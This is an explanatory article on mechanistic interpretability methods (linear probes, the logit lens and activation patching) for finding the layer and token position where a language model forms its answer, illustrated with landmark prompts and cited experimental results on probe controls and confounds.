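# Linear probes, the logit lens and activation patching: finding where a language model forms its answer

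## What it means to ask where an answer forms

Linear probes, the logit lens and activation patching are methods for finding the layer and prompt position where a language model forms its answer to a question. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its outputs. Researchers often use the methods together, but each measures something different, so a claim like "the answer forms at layer 20" can be true by one measure and false by another.

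The example is the factual prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which a competent model continues with "Rome". The rival answer is "Paris", which is correct for a second prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of".

### From prompt to answer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

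Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens: at every position it gives weights to that position and the ones before it, and gathers information from them accordingly. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector that comes in. Both add to it, so that at any one position

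$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $x_\ell$ is the vector entering layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; layers read from it and write to it, and whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. The value of the vector at a particular layer and position is an activation.

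After the last layer the model rescales the vector to a standard size, a step known as final normalisation, and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, the token's logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the model picks its next token from those. It does this at every position, but for the Colosseum prompt only the prediction at the last token, "of", matters. That is the answer position. Since each logit is the product of one row of the unembedding with the same vector, the contest between the two cities comes down to a single number, the logit difference:

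$$\text{logit}(\text{Rome}) - \text{logit}(\text{Paris}) = (u_{\text{Rome}} - u_{\text{Paris}}) \cdot \text{norm}(x_{\text{final}})$$

$u_{\text{Rome}}$ and $u_{\text{Paris}}$ are the rows for Rome and Paris. If the two logits are equal, the cities are equally probable. If Rome's logit is higher by 3, Rome is about twenty times as probable as Paris, because the ratio of their probabilities is $e^3$.

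### Decodable, output-ready, causally used

Asking whether an answer has formed in the layer 20 activation at the answer position can mean three things. The answer is decodable if the activation contains enough information to tell Rome prompts from Paris prompts. It is output-ready if the activation already points in the direction that the unembedding scores as "Rome". The activation is causally used if changing it would change the model's answer. If the unembedding consistently picks the right city from the activation across prompts, the answer must also be decodable, because the unembedding is itself a linear readout. But a decodable answer need not be output-ready, and neither property shows whether the rest of the network uses the activation.

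A linear probe tests whether the answer is decodable. The researcher runs many prompts about landmarks through the model, saves the activation at one layer and position each time, labels each activation with the correct city, and fits a linear classifier that predicts the label from the activation. This does not change the model. If the classifier also succeeds on landmarks outside its training data, the city is decodable at that layer and position. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the technique and found that classes became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. For example, in *Not Just RLHF* (2026), Kumarappan and Mujoo trained one probe per layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict which of four letters was the right answer to a multiple-choice question, a task on which guessing scores 25%.

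The logit lens tests whether the answer is output-ready, without any training. The researcher takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to it, skipping the remaining layers. This produces a ranking of the whole vocabulary, in which Rome may be first or five-hundredth. Applied after the last layer, the lens reproduces the model's real output. *Inside the Loop* (2026), a study of transformers that send their activations through the same layers several times, cites the lens's lack of a learned readout as an advantage over a probe.

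That difference can shift the apparent location of an answer by several layers. The model TabPFN makes predictions from tables of numbers rather than text, but researchers can examine it in the same way. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), probes recovered the results of simple arithmetic relations as early as layer 5, while the logit lens converged on the true result only around layer 8. Some gap is expected, because a probe can use whichever direction best separates the answers, while the lens has to use the output layer's direction. Still, for about three layers the result was available in a form that the output layer could not yet use.

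Activation patching tests whether the output depends on an activation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. For the two landmarks, an experimenter first runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations (the source run). The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt (the destination run), but overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. The remaining layers run as usual, and the experimenter measures how far the logit difference has moved from Rome towards Paris, then repeats the procedure at the other layers and positions.

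Lincroft and colleagues show one such patch on nearly this pair of prompts. They read the layer-20 activation at the token "Tower" with the logit lens, which ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. When they copied that activation into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer, the model's completion changed from Rome to Paris. This is only one example, but it shows that patching an activation can change the model's answer to a city even when the lens ranks a country above that city.

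### Layer and position

The patch worked at the token "Tower" even though that is not the answer position. A search for where an answer forms therefore covers a grid of layers and token positions. For a ten-token prompt in a 32-layer model, the grid has 320 cells.

A position can read only from itself and earlier positions, which limits what some cells can contain. The activations at "Colosseum" are the same whether the prompt goes on "is in the city of" or "opened to the public in the year", because later text cannot affect them. They may hold Rome as one fact among many about the building, but not as the answer to this question. A later step has to select that fact, and attention has to move it to the answer position, because no other part of the network moves information between positions.

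Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this movement in GPT-2 and a somewhat larger open model, GPT-J. They first converted the activation at the last token of the subject (here, the end of "Colosseum") into a ranking of the vocabulary and counted how many of the top 50 tokens occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. The share rose layer by layer to nearly half. Then they blocked attention from the answer position to selected earlier tokens, a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation ("is in the city of"), cut it by 35–45% and had the largest effect at earlier layers. They inferred that recall happens in three steps. First, early MLP blocks add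 facts about the subject at its last token. Next, the relation reaches the answer position. Attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, then extract the fact that fits the relation. They observed this extraction in about 70% of predictions.

Patching shows a similar pattern with a sharper transition. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) swapped activations between prompts such as "capital of France" and "capital of Japan" in four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. In early and middle layers, patching the country's token switched the answer 90–100% of the time, while patching the final token switched it about 2.4% of the time. In late layers, patching the final token switched the answer 88–97% of the time, and patching the country's token did so only 2–4% of the time. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, this change happened around layers 20 to 22.

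In the first layers, the activation at "France" is little more than the word itself, so overwriting it with the activation from "Japan" is close to retyping the prompt. A high success rate there shows that the answer depends on which country the prompt names, but not that the model has already worked out "Paris" by that point. Evidence for that step has to come from elsewhere, such as the vocabulary rankings of Geva and colleagues.

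In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found a different route for sums of three numbers, which Llama-3-8B can complete in one step. They prevented the tokens from exchanging any information about the particular numbers until about halfway up the network, then let the last token read from the others for only two layers before cutting it off again. The restricted model still correctly answered 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right. Almost all the arithmetic specific to the sum can therefore happen at the last token, with the other positions supplying little more than their numbers. The restricted model did less well on some other operations, such as multiplication (71%).

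The location is different again when the prompt itself supplies a fact, such as the name of the user's dog, and then asks for it. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026), patching the subject's token in the question recovered none of the change in the answer at any depth, while patching the position where the prompt had stated the value recovered all of it up to the late layers. There may also be more than one route to an answer. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) looked at facts that depend on a date, such as who held an office in a given year, and found two parallel channels. One runs through the subject's token, and the other carries the date directly to the final position. Most queries used both channels, and the channels' contributions added up.

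### Observing and intervening

Probes and the logit lens analyse activations recorded from a model's run without changing the run, while patching changes the run itself. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe this difference using the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates questions about association (does A go along with B?) from questions about intervention (does changing A change B?). They place probes and the logit lens on the lower, associational rung and patching on the interventional one, and evidence from a lower rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher one.

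A probe can decode an answer from activations that the model does not use to produce it. Suppose an early layer writes the landmark's identity into the residual stream, and later layers use it along two paths, one that produces the answer and another that tracks whether the text sounds like a travel guide. A probe trained on activations from the second path might predict "Rome" almost perfectly, since the landmark determines the city, but erasing those activations would not change the model's output.

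The logit lens uses the model's own unembedding, so it can look like stronger evidence, but in a normal run the unembedding never receives a layer-20 activation by itself. It receives that activation plus everything the later layers add, and those additions may cancel what the lens displayed. A high rank for Rome at layer 20 shows how the unembedding would score Rome from that activation alone. This describes the vector's direction but doesn't establish its effect on the answer.

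With patching, the researcher sets the activation and holds the rest of the destination prompt fixed, so any change in the output is an effect of the swap. The conclusion covers only the prompts tested and the difference between them. Both landmark prompts ask for a city, for example, so swapping activations between them will not reveal which parts of the network establish that the answer should be a city. A successful patch also does not rule out that a patch elsewhere would have worked, which is why Joshi and colleagues object to calling a component "the" mechanism on such evidence.

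Published claims often go further than this. Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and had language models grade the wording of each claim against the method behind it. People checked some of the results. Between 47% and 54% of the claims used language stronger than the method could support, depending on how strictly one reads conventional phrases. A typical example is saying "the model encodes X" based on a probe. The count measures wording, and Joshi and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence that the findings are unreliable. The last column of the table gives wording that each method can support on its own.

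| Method | Question | What it needs | Strongest claim it supports alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Is the answer decodable here? | Many prompts with known labels, some of them held back for testing | A linear classifier can recover the city from this layer and position, on prompts of this kind |
| Logit lens | Is the answer output-ready here? | A single prompt and the model's own final normalisation and unembedding | The output layer, applied at this point, would score Rome above Paris |
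| Activation patching | Does the output depend on what is here? | Two matched prompts with different answers, and access to overwrite activations | Replacing this activation moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, on the prompts tested |

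## Choosing the prompts, token positions and answer labels

Before measuring anything, a researcher has to decide what counts as "the answer", which prompts to run and which positions to read. The answer is clear for the Colosseum prompt, because a competent model names the right city in one word. When a model makes mistakes or has to reply with a letter, "the answer" can mean four different things.

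### Four labels for one answer

- The correct answer is the option that the answer key marks as right.
- The model's answer is the option that the model picks.
- Correctness is whether those two match.
- The symbol is the token that expresses the model's pick, such as "B".

Suppose a model answers four two-option questions, and its activation at some layer and position is a single number. The values are invented.

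| Landmark | Options | Correct city | Model's city | Model right? | Symbol | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum | A. Rome, B. Paris | Rome | Rome | yes | A | +2 |
| Trevi Fountain | A. Paris, B. Rome | Rome | Paris | no | A | −2 |
| Louvre | A. Rome, B. Paris | Paris | Rome | no | A | +2 |
| Eiffel Tower | A. Rome, B. Paris | Paris | Paris | yes | B | −2 |

The activation matches the model's city in every row. The Colosseum and the Louvre have the same activation but are in different cities, so no probe could read the correct city from it. Those two rows also show that the activation doesn't encode whether the answer is correct, and the Trevi Fountain and Eiffel Tower rows show that it doesn't encode the symbol. A real activation contains thousands of numbers, and another of them might track the correct city. Even then, a linear probe could not separate right answers from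 wrong ones, because correctness depends on whether that number agrees with the one for the model's city.

If we delete the two questions that the model got wrong, the same activation perfectly predicts the correct city, the model's city and the symbol in the remaining rows, and correctness no longer varies.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) avoided this by including as many wrong answers as right ones. They gave Gemma 2 2B 800 three-digit additions and trained separate probes to predict the first digit of the model's answer, the first digit of the correct answer, and whether the two matched. In the last layers, the better probes predicted each label with about 90% accuracy or more. The input numbers were already readable at layer 5, but the correct digit became readable only much deeper. If the probes had been adding the inputs themselves,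 they could have predicted the correct digit at layer 5 too. Sun and colleagues therefore concluded that the model's activations contain at least partial information about the right result even when its output is wrong.

A probe does not always learn the label it is trained on. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained a probe on the letters that Qwen3-8B went on to give to multiple-choice questions. On the 102 test questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's letter 79.8% of the time and the correct letter 11.5%. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite for a probe trained on the same kind of label. On 155 wrong answers, that probe picked the correct option 69.7% of the time and the model's own option 17.4%. Most of the model's answers were right in both studies, so a probe could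 score well overall by learning either label. The two labels differ only when the model is wrong, so those are the cases that show which one the probe learned.

Correctness labels can also be confounded with other properties, such as the model's own judgement of an answer. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) tested probes on answers that the model had misjudged. In all eight tests, probes built from correctness labels tended to rank wrong answers that the model judged correct above correct answers that it judged wrong. The choice of questions can introduce another confound. If a dataset mixes easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training data ends, the correct answers are almost exactly the ones about older events. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) avoids this by adding questions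 about obscure older facts that the model gets wrong, then testing the probe on older questions only. The answer key may also be wrong. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) audited 827 multiple-choice questions and disputed the official answer to 93 of them (11.2%).

### Prompts that differ in one respect

Patching needs pairs of prompts, and probes benefit from them too. The Colosseum and Eiffel Tower prompts share their wording apart from the landmark, so a difference between their activations cannot come from the phrasing of the question. The choice of second prompt also determines what the experiment tests. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives the example of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". If the second prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment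 tests how the model prefers Mary to a random name, which is a different task from producing "Mary".

Changing one word can still change two things inside the model. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave models the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". With the number 7, the condition is true and the answer is "dog". Replacing 7 with 3 makes the condition false and the answer "cat". Patching an activation from the second prompt into the first should therefore produce "cat" whether that activation carries the condition's truth value or the answer word.

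Adding prompts with the two outputs swapped separates the condition from the answer word. Under the swapped rule, 7 still makes the condition true, but the answer is now "cat". If a patch from this prompt leaves the answer as "dog", the activation carries the condition, and if the answer changes to "cat", it carries the word. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, such patches at the last token never changed the answer at layers 20 to 22 but changed it 99% of the time at layer 23. Patches from the prompt with the swapped rule and the number 3 showed the opposite pattern. The original pair alone would not have revealed this shift, because its patches would have succeeded on both sides of the boundary.

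Mueller and colleagues use a similar design for multiple-choice questions. Suppose the destination prompt lists four cities under A to D with Rome third, so the answer is "C". The source prompt lists the same cities under W to Z with Rome first, so the answer is "W". If the patched model outputs "A", the activation carried the answer's place in the list. If it outputs "W", the activation carried the letter.

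### Balancing, reordering and relettering

If A is the correct answer to 40% of the questions, a probe that always predicts A scores 40%, and a model biased towards A scores higher than its knowledge warrants. Spreading the correct answers evenly over the options removes this advantage. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out that a model that always gives the same letter then scores 25% on four-option questions. A model biased towards A will still answer A more than a quarter of the time, so the baseline for a probe trained on the model's answers is the frequency of its most common answer.

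Showing the same question with its options in different orders separates the effect of an option's content from the effect of its position. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, randomised the order of "yes" and "no" and converted the model's answer letters back into those words before training their probes, so a probe that had learned only the letter would fail. The orders should be drawn without repeats, because independent draws can produce the same order twice. *Position Matters More Than Channel* drew five orders independently for each of 3,000 questions, and two of the five were identical for 23% of the questions.

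Reordering the options doesn't separate position from letter, because the third option is always C. Reassigning the letters while keeping the options in place separates the two. Using this method, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* that the winning option becomes decodable before its letter does.

### Screening for questions the model can answer

Researchers usually discard questions that the model gets wrong. This matters for patching because if the model already answers "Paris" to the Colosseum prompt, a patch from the Eiffel Tower prompt can't change its answer to "Paris". *Answer, Assemble, Ace* requires the model to answer both prompts correctly, with different answers. Thavarasa and Sukumar set a minimum accuracy of 85% for each model and language, then kept only the items for which the model got all four prompts right. Testing each question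 under several option orders also removes most lucky guesses. A model guessing among four options has a one in four chance of being right on a single try, but only about a one in a thousand chance of being right five times in a row.

The drawback of screening, as the four-landmark table showed, is that the correct answer and the model's answer become the same label, and correctness no longer varies. The remaining questions are also easier than the original set, and an explanation based on them may apply only to the model's successes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* using circuits, small sets of model components that are supposed to reproduce the whole model's behaviour on a task. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, four circuits for GPT-2 small matched 97.3–99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors.

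Adding errors to the data does not fully solve the problem. In a test on science questions, 38.4% of the examples used to find a circuit were errors, yet one of the resulting circuits reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Such gaps arise partly because the model tends to score the right and wrong answers almost equally when it makes an error, so small changes can flip its choice. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong choices with equally close scores, several gaps on the science questions shrank, but those on the Mary-and-John sentences remained. A sensible compromise is to exclude questions the model gets wrong from the patching experiment, report how many were excluded, and keep them as a separate test set.

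### Which token position to read

Researchers usually choose the answer position, which is the last prompt token, but a signal found there may have come from an earlier token. In multiple-choice prompts, the line break after the final option is the earliest position from which the model can compare all the options. For questions about a named thing, the last token of the name is usually the best choice, because the earlier tokens of a name like "Colosseum" give the model only part of the word. Names vary in length, so researchers should match positions by role ("last token of the landmark") instead of counting tokens from the start.

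Thavarasa and Sukumar show how much the choice of token position matters. Patching the number's token changed Gemma-3-4B's answer most often at layers 14 and 15 (83% and 75% of the time) and had no effect by layer 20. At the last token, the condition was clearest at layers 21 and 22. Someone who examined only the last token would place the comparison with 5 several layers too late.

The choice of metric can also affect how important a token position appears. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the last subject token in GPT-2 XL appeared more important when judged by the change in probability than by the change in logit difference.

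Chain-of-thought reasoning adds many more token positions, because the model writes intermediate steps before its final answer and uses them as input for what follows. It also makes the candidate the model is about to mention a competing label. Han and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and recorded the activation just before the reasoning first named a wrong candidate. One probe predicted the candidate about to appear with 96.6% accuracy, while another, trained on the final answer, reached 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. A candidate found at such a position may therefore be only the next word the model will write.

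This is not a general rule. In their experiment with Qwen3-8B on ordinary multiple-choice questions, the final answer was much easier to decode than the next letter to be mentioned. The model, task, positions and type of probe all differed between the two experiments, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. However, training a probe for each label at the same position shows which label is easier to decode in a given setup.

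### Do answers exist before the written reasoning?

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Findings of EACL, 2026), Kudo, Aoki and colleagues searched for answers at every layer and token, in both the question and the written reasoning. Their problems were chains of small equations, such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". The model had to write out the steps, including "B=5", before giving A=6. The five difficulty levels differed in the number of steps, the order of the equations and whether one equation was irrelevant. Every value was a single digit, and all problems at a level had the same layout, so their token positions lined up exactly.

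At each level, they trained a separate linear probe for every combination of position, layer and variable, with 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. They counted a value as available from the first position where the best layer's probe exceeded 90% accuracy. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B at three of the levels.

| Problem | Value | Steps needed | Best accuracy before reasoning | Best accuracy during reasoning |
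|---|---|---|---|---|
| A=1+B, B=2 | B | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| | A | 1 | 35.8% | 100% |
| A=1+B, B=2+3 | B | 1 | 50.5% | 100% |
| | A | 2 | 17.9% | over 97% |
| A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2 | C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| | B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| | A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

Before the reasoning began, only the value stated in the question passed the threshold. Nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters showed the same pattern on the two-step problem. Before the reasoning, accuracy was 18–26% for the final answer and 29–67% for the intermediate value, B. During the reasoning, both exceeded 93% in every model. Five of the nine models scored exactly 17.8% for the final answer beforehand, which suggests that their probes were only predicting the most common digit. An accuracy of 50% for B misses the threshold but is far above 17.8%, so some information about B was already present before the reasoning.

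The probes learned to predict the correct values rather than the models' answers, but the two were mostly the same because the models solved nearly all the problems. When Llama-3.2-3B made a mistake, the probe had often predicted the correct digit at an earlier step.

Kudo and colleagues also patched activations in Qwen2.5-7B, one equation and four layers at a time. Patching the written reasoning could change the final answer, especially at the most recent relevant equations, while patching the question had little effect. They held the original reasoning text fixed, so the model could still read "B=5" even after a patch had altered B in the question. The result shows that the model relies on the written steps when they are present, but it is weaker evidence that the model had worked out nothing beforehand.

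A December 2024 version of the study, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, reached a different conclusion about one-step sums. Its probes recovered B in the two-step problem with 99.7% accuracy before the reasoning began, compared with 50.5% in the final version. The choice of test prompts probably explains the difference. The final version keeps every arithmetic expression in the test set out of the training set. Only 110 additions and subtractions of two one-digit numbers give a one-digit result, so a probe trained on all of them can learn to match "2+3" with 5 even if the model hasn't added the numbers.

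On other tasks, a model's answer can be predicted from its activations before the reasoning begins. Cox and colleagues probed five models at the last token before the reasoning and measured how well the probe's score separated eventual "yes" answers from "no" answers, using AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.81–1.00 for questions about anachronisms, social norms and sports, but 0.69–0.88 for logical deduction, the task on which writing out the steps helped most. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that, on a general-knowledge test, DeepSeek-R1's final answer was decodable above chance before its reasoning began. On harder science questions, the answer emerged more gradually. These results fit with those of Kudo and colleagues if models form answers early when they can recall or judge them at once, and compute the rest as they write.

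### Recording the total probability of the candidates

An intervention can also break the output. Suppose a model gives Rome a probability of 0.80 and Paris 0.10, and after a patch gives Rome 0.001 and Paris 0.004. The logit difference between Rome and Paris has moved from +2.1 to −1.4, which looks like a change of answer. In fact the model has almost stopped naming either city. The logit difference cannot reveal this, because it ignores every other token in the vocabulary. The sum

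$$P_{\text{total}} = P(\text{Rome}) + P(\text{Paris})$$

does reveal it, having fallen from 0.90 to 0.005.

Thavarasa and Sukumar count a patch as changing the answer only if the two candidates together keep a probability of at least 0.30. Under this rule, replacing an activation with a random vector of the same length changed the answer about 2% of the time. Cox and colleagues pushed activations hard in random directions without such a check. The share of changed answers levelled off near 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two options, and more of the outputs became unreadable.

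The cut-off of 0.30 is a convention, so it is better to record the total for every patch than only whether it passed. It is also better to record each answer's logit separately. As Heimersheim and Nanda note, a logit difference can improve because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell. A patch that only lowers the logit for "Rome" improves the difference without raising the logit for "Paris".

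## Training a linear probe and testing what its accuracy means

After choosing the prompts, labels and token positions, a researcher can train the probe with little computing power. Interpreting its accuracy is harder, because a probe can score well for reasons unrelated to how the model answers.

### Fitting the probe

Suppose a researcher has saved the layer-20 activation at the answer position for 1,000 prompts, half about landmarks in Rome and half about landmarks in Paris. These activations are vectors $h_1$ to $h_{1000}$, with labels $y_i = 1$ for Rome and $y_i = 0$ for Paris.

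The next step is to divide the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set. All versions of a question should go in the same set. If one prompt about the Colosseum is in the training set and a reworded version is in the test set, the probe can classify the reworded one correctly by matching the landmark to its label from training.

Most studies then fit a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability using a function $\sigma$ that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

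$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

Training finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \alpha \lVert w \rVert_2^2$$

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this version to predict whether a sentence is grammatical. The sum grows when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The term with $\alpha$ is the regularisation penalty, which grows with the size of the weights. The researcher uses the validation set to choose its strength. For more than two cities, the probe has one set of weights per city and a softmax replaces $\sigma$.

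The penalty matters because an activation often contains more numbers than the study has prompts. Some set of weights will then fit almost any training labels perfectly, so only accuracy on held-out data is informative.

A simpler alternative subtracts the average Paris activation from the average Rome activation:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{Rome}} - \bar{h}_{\text{Paris}}$$

The score of a new activation is $v \cdot h$. Logistic regression also accounts for how activations vary within each city, so it can find a different direction. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, compared the two methods on three kinds of error that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes on medical exam questions. The directions differed clearly but classified the errors about equally well (51.2% and 51.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%). A successful probe therefore doesn't identify a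 unique direction, which matters when someone tries to use that direction to change the model.

### Choosing a score, a layer and a test set

Accuracy is harder to interpret when the labels are unbalanced, as they were in Liu's main experiment. The probe had to identify "overthinking", Liu's label for wrong answers to questions that the model gets right in at least six of ten attempts. Only a third of the errors had this label, so a classifier that never predicted overthinking would score 66.7%. The probe scored 71.6%. It correctly classified 90% of the other errors but only 34% of the overthinking ones, so its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, was about 62%.

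AUC avoids this problem. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it does not depend on how common each label is or where the researcher sets the threshold. Liu's probe had an AUC of 0.672.

The researcher repeats this procedure at every layer. Reporting only the highest score from dozens of layers exaggerates the result, since some layer will do well by luck. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes with random labels had an average AUC of 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer reached as high as 0.622. Probes with real labels scored 0.71–0.77, which is above that range, but a best-layer AUC of 0.60 would have meant little. Choosing the layer on the validation set removes this bias.

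Finally, the researcher should test the probe on new data. Liu trained another probe to predict whether an answer was correct. Its AUC was 0.716 on held-out responses to the training questions but 0.610 on the official test questions, where the model also sampled its words with less randomness. For the landmarks, the researcher could train on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and test on "To visit the Colosseum, book a flight to". If accuracy falls sharply, the probe probably relied on something specific to the first template. A partial drop is common. Liu's overthinking probe reached a balanced accuracy of 61.4% on science and engineering questions without retraining, while a probe trained on those questions reached 70.0%.

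### Controls and the mistakes they prevent

Each control below repeats the experiment with one change. A high score on the control undermines the conclusion in the last column.

| Control | What the researcher does | Conclusion at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Retrains the probe on randomly reassigned labels | The score is too high to be luck |
| Control task | Gives each landmark a random label and keeps it in every prompt | The probe reads the city and has not just memorised landmarks |
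| Input-only baseline | Predicts the label from the prompt's words or numbers | The model has added something to its input |
| Layer-0 baseline | Trains the probe on the token vectors that enter the first layer | The layers have added something to the tokens |
| Randomised network | Probes a network with the same design but untrained or shuffled weights | The model learned to represent the property |

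Shuffled labels are the easiest control to pass. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe at layer 11 identified with 63.6% accuracy which of ten emotions a description matched. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to 10.6%, about chance. But a classifier that used only weighted word counts scored 54.6%, and a probe on the token embeddings scored 54.5%. The layer-11 probe therefore beat the shuffled-label control by 53 percentage points, but these two baselines by only about nine.

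The number of shuffles limits how strong the evidence can be. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used 20 shuffles per test, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. It also shuffled labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length and type, so a probe that relied on those properties would still do well on the control.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applied the same idea to token positions. Its probes predicted whether a patch from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patches from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting an activation's position. Shuffling the labels among activations from the same position preserves that shortcut but removes any other link between activations and labels. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average of 0.284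 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests how much a probe can learn by memorisation. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign words to 45 grammatical categories. For the control task, they gave each word a random category and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in ELMo's training would have led it to represent these random categories, so a probe could learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined "selectivity" as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

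A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The hidden layer improved accuracy on the real task by just 0.1 points but made the probe much more able to memorise, which is a good argument for linear probes. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's first two layers differently. Accuracy was slightly higher at the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher at the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise at the first. A half-point lead in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a property is located in a particular layer.

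*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solution is to memorise each word's label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule gets a worse score even if it eventually becomes accurate.

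High selectivity rules out memorised words as the explanation for a probe's accuracy, but the probe may still be detecting some other difference between the two groups of prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. The control task is also unnecessary if no landmark appears in both the training and test sets, because memorised labels then don't help on the test set.

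Some baselines score at chance by construction. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) probed video-language models for whether they had seen enough of a video to answer a question. At the final text token, the layer-0 vector was the same for every clip, so the AUC was exactly 0.500. Likewise, every landmark prompt ends in "of", so a layer-0 probe at that position can do no better than chance. This result checks the code but is no evidence about later layers. A useful baseline has information that differs between inputs. For the videos, one such baseline used only brightness, contrast and motion, and had an AUC of 0.58–0.66. The weakest model result still beat its baseline by 0.16. For the landmarks, the equivalent would be a probe on the layer-0 vectors of "Colosseum".

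A network with random weights is a useful baseline because it still combines its inputs in thousands of ways, and a linear probe can often find a combination that happens to track the label. If it does, training may contribute little to the probe's high accuracy on the trained model.

### A near-perfect probe that detected an instruction

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, looked for cognitive biases in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, such as being swayed by an irrelevant example. They built pairs of prompts, one biased and one neutral, and trained probes to tell them apart at the last token. Average accuracy was above 99% for all four families of bias, and it was already that high at layer 0. Shuffling the labels lowered it to about 50%.

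The neutral prompts contained a warning that the biased ones did not, such as "Think carefully and base your decision only on the objective facts", so the probes only had to detect the warning. Shuffling the labels could not expose this, because the warning did predict the label. Huang and colleagues recognised the problem from the accuracy at layer 0 and from the accuracy at the best layer, which was exactly 100% for all 30 types of judgement bias. They describe layer 0 as containing only token embeddings, but when both versions end in the same token, its embedding is the same in both. "Layer 0" therefore probably means the output of the first layer, where attention can already have brought in information about the warning.

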